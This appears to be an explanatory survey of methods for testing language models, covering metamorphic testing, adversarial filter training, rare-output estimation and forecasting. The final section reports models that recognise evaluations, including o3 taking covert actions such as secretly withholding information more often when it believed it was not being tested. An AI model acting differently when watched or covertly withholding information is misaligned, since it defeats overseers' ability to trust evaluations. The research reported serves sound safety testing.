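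Changed labels are again a problem here, so many of the recorded failures may not have been errors. The 2024 version of GPT-4o also did well on the filtered questions, so the result is not clear evidence that models have improved.

The filtering also has weaknesses. GPT-5.5 kept 12 percent of the questions, while a second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36 percent. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no human panel resolved the differences. Language models may also be more likely to call a remark ambiguous if it is the kind that misleads them, so the filter could remove real failures along with unfair questions. A sample of 117 questions is also too small to rule out an increase of several points. Ambiguity does not explain every failure in the original study, since the models got the kiwi problem wrong even though it has only one sensible answer.

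### Consistency rules and false alarms

Metamorphic relations can test models on a much wider range of tasks than school mathematics. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier research and implemented 36 of them. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all now old. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and identifying how two people or things in a text are related.

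On average, the models violated the relations in 18 percent of tests. The rate was 14 percent for GPT-4 and 21 percent for Hermes 2, but it varied far more between relations, from 0 to 80 percent. The average therefore depends heavily on which relations the tester includes.

Cho and colleagues then read 967 of the violations and judged 62 percent to be real faults and 38 percent to be false alarms. The most common cause of false alarms was changing the input too much or too little. For example, one mutation misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and a model can't reasonably be expected to recognise that word. Other false alarms came from a second program, which scored how similar two answers were in meaning. It sometimes failed to match "unknown" with a longer statement that meant the same thing. It also counted "son" and "successor" as inconsistent descriptions of how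 Charles II was related to Charles I, although both are correct.

If the 62 percent applied to all violations, the rate of real faults would be about 11 percent instead of 18 percent. This correction is rough because the researchers sampled equally from each combination of model, task and relation rather than in proportion to the number of violations.

The relations also missed many errors. Cho and colleagues used the datasets' labels to check each model's answer to the original input. In about 27 percent of tests, that answer was wrong but the model passed because it was consistently wrong. In another 10 percent, the answer was wrong and the model violated the relation. The relations therefore flagged only about a quarter of the wrong original answers, although some answers that the labels marked as wrong were acceptable alternatives. In a further 11 percent of tests, the original answer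 was right but the model violated the relation, which may reveal an error that the labels alone would miss.

Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. When the researchers ran the 99,099 failing tests nine more times, 28 percent failed on all ten runs and 62 percent failed on at least six. A single run per prompt is therefore a noisy measure of which prompts are difficult, even if the overall failure rate is stable.

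### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to establish

A tester of an MNIST classifier can compare a fuzzed digit with all 60,000 training images. Outsiders can't do this for most language models because the developers don't disclose the training data. Developers would also have difficulty, because the data is vast and a search for exact matches would miss paraphrases and translations.

A question may also be new as a string of words but familiar as a type of problem. Changing 44 kiwis to 37 probably produces a sentence that no one has written before, yet the model may have seen thousands of problems with the same structure. Whether the new question is out-of-distribution then depends on which features count. Długosz and colleagues measured a shift in the size of the numbers between the original questions and the new versions. The share of numbers up to a given size differed by at most 12 percentage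 points. But this doesn't show how far either set of questions is from the training data.

Uncertainty about training data makes both good and bad results harder to interpret. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and the main set of generated questions in 2024, so later models may have trained on them. A low failure rate on GSM-Symbolic in 2026 could reflect memory rather than generalisation. Cho and colleagues suspected something similar when models sometimes did unexpectedly well on badly garbled questions. A drop in accuracy on new versions may mean that a model had memorised the originals, that the new versions are harder, or both.

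A tester can reduce the problem by writing new questions after a model's training ends and keeping them private. This rules out copying, but the new questions may still resemble questions in the training data. It is safer to describe the shift relative to a known reference set, for example "the same questions with larger numbers", than to call the prompts out-of-distribution.

### Rare failures and determined testers

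A language model can fail rarely on ordinary prompts and still have failures that people find easily. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They had a language model continue short passages of fiction and trained a second model to filter out any continuation in which someone got hurt. With a very cautious threshold, the filter cut the share of such continuations on ordinary passages from about 2.4 percent to about 0.003 percent.

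The researchers then paid people to write injurious passages that the filter would miss. At first this took about 20 minutes per passage, or 13 with a software tool that suggested changes. After the filter had gone through several rounds of training on such passages, writing one that it missed took 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it, but the failure rate on ordinary passages stayed roughly the same. Because the time needed to find a failure can change while the failure rate does not, a product that attracts determined users needs both measurements. Success rates from automated searches for harmful outputs are hard to compare unless the searches use the same requests, number of attempts and judge.

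### Probabilities too small to sample

Ordinary testing can't measure a failure that happens once in a hundred million prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate the probability of such a failure without waiting for it to occur. The study used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The "failure" was the model choosing a particular next token.

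To obtain the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, so plain sampling would nearly always have found nothing. They tested two methods based on importance sampling and two that extrapolate from the model's internal values:

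- **Independent token gradients:** calculate how much each possible input token tends to raise the target token's score, and draw helpful tokens more often. Reweight the results to correct for this.
- **Metropolis–Hastings sampling:** start from one input and repeatedly propose replacing a single token, favouring inputs that give the target a high score. This can find combinations of tokens that work only together.
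- **Quadratic logit decomposition:** record the final internal values for ordinary inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. Recombine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and count how many would produce the target.
- **Gaussian logit difference:** record how far the target's score falls below the highest score on each input, fit a bell curve to these gaps, and read off the probability that the target would win.

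The methods based on importance sampling were the most accurate. Token gradients did better on the smaller models and Metropolis–Hastings on the larger ones. Quadratic decomposition came next, and the bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton scored the error as:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so this measure punishes false reassurance more heavily.

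The methods would probably perform worse in a real test than these rankings suggest. Before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens, which nobody would know in a real test. The inputs were also unrealistic because every token was drawn independently, and the failure was a single token rather than a long harmful reply. For the rarest tokens, even the "true" probability is uncertain, since an event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

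Importance sampling must also find at least one input that causes the failure. Quadratic decomposition does not need one, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that values can be uncorrelated without being independent, in which case the method may be biased. Suppose that both parts are extreme on the same 1 in 1,000 inputs, that each is independently positive or negative with equal probability, and that the failure occurs only when both are extreme and positive. The parts are uncorrelated, and the true failure rate is 1 in 4,000. Treating them as independent gives an estimate of 1 in 4 million.

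### From a small test to millions of prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address a related problem with full-sized models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A developer may test a few thousand prompts before release, but users may send billions. Because a model's replies are partly random, each prompt has its own "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. The researchers estimate this by sampling many replies or, for a specific harmful text, by multiplying the model's probabilities for its tokens. Even a probability of one in a million can therefore be measurable.

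The forecast uses only the test prompts with the highest values of p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that these follow a simple pattern:

share of prompts with elicitation probability above p ≈ C × (−ln p)^k

The tester fits C and k to the highest elicitation probabilities and extends the curve to rarer prompts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, ten have an elicitation probability p above 1 in a million and one has a p above 1 in 10,000. Prompts above the second threshold are ten times rarer, and −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Reaching one prompt in a million takes three more tenfold steps, and dividing 9.2 by 1.5 three times gives 2.7. The worst of a million prompts would therefore produce the harmful behaviour about 7 percent of the time, although a developer who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts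 once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against sets of prompts up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set and report that 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure will probably appear after release, but too rough to show that a model meets a strict limit. The method assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, so the forecast no longer applies if users start to share a phrase that reliably produces the failure.

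### Models that recognise a test

All these estimates assume that a model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same request from a user. Language models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Generated prompts may be easy to recognise because they contain stock names, oddly convenient numbers or opportunities to misbehave that real users rarely present.

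In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models to identify which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, which is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

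Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from users, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was in a test and more common if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

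By 2026, models' awareness of being tested had begun to limit what some tests could establish. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw the model remark on being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment from the results without substantial further experiments.

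Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of test prompts as tests, and fails on 1 percent of the prompts it takes for tests and 5 percent of the others. The measured failure rate would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 percent. If the model mistakes 10 percent of users' requests for tests, its failure rate in use would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6 percent. To reduce this bias, testers can build prompts from real requests, with users' permission, and check whether the model can still tell them apart from ordinary use.
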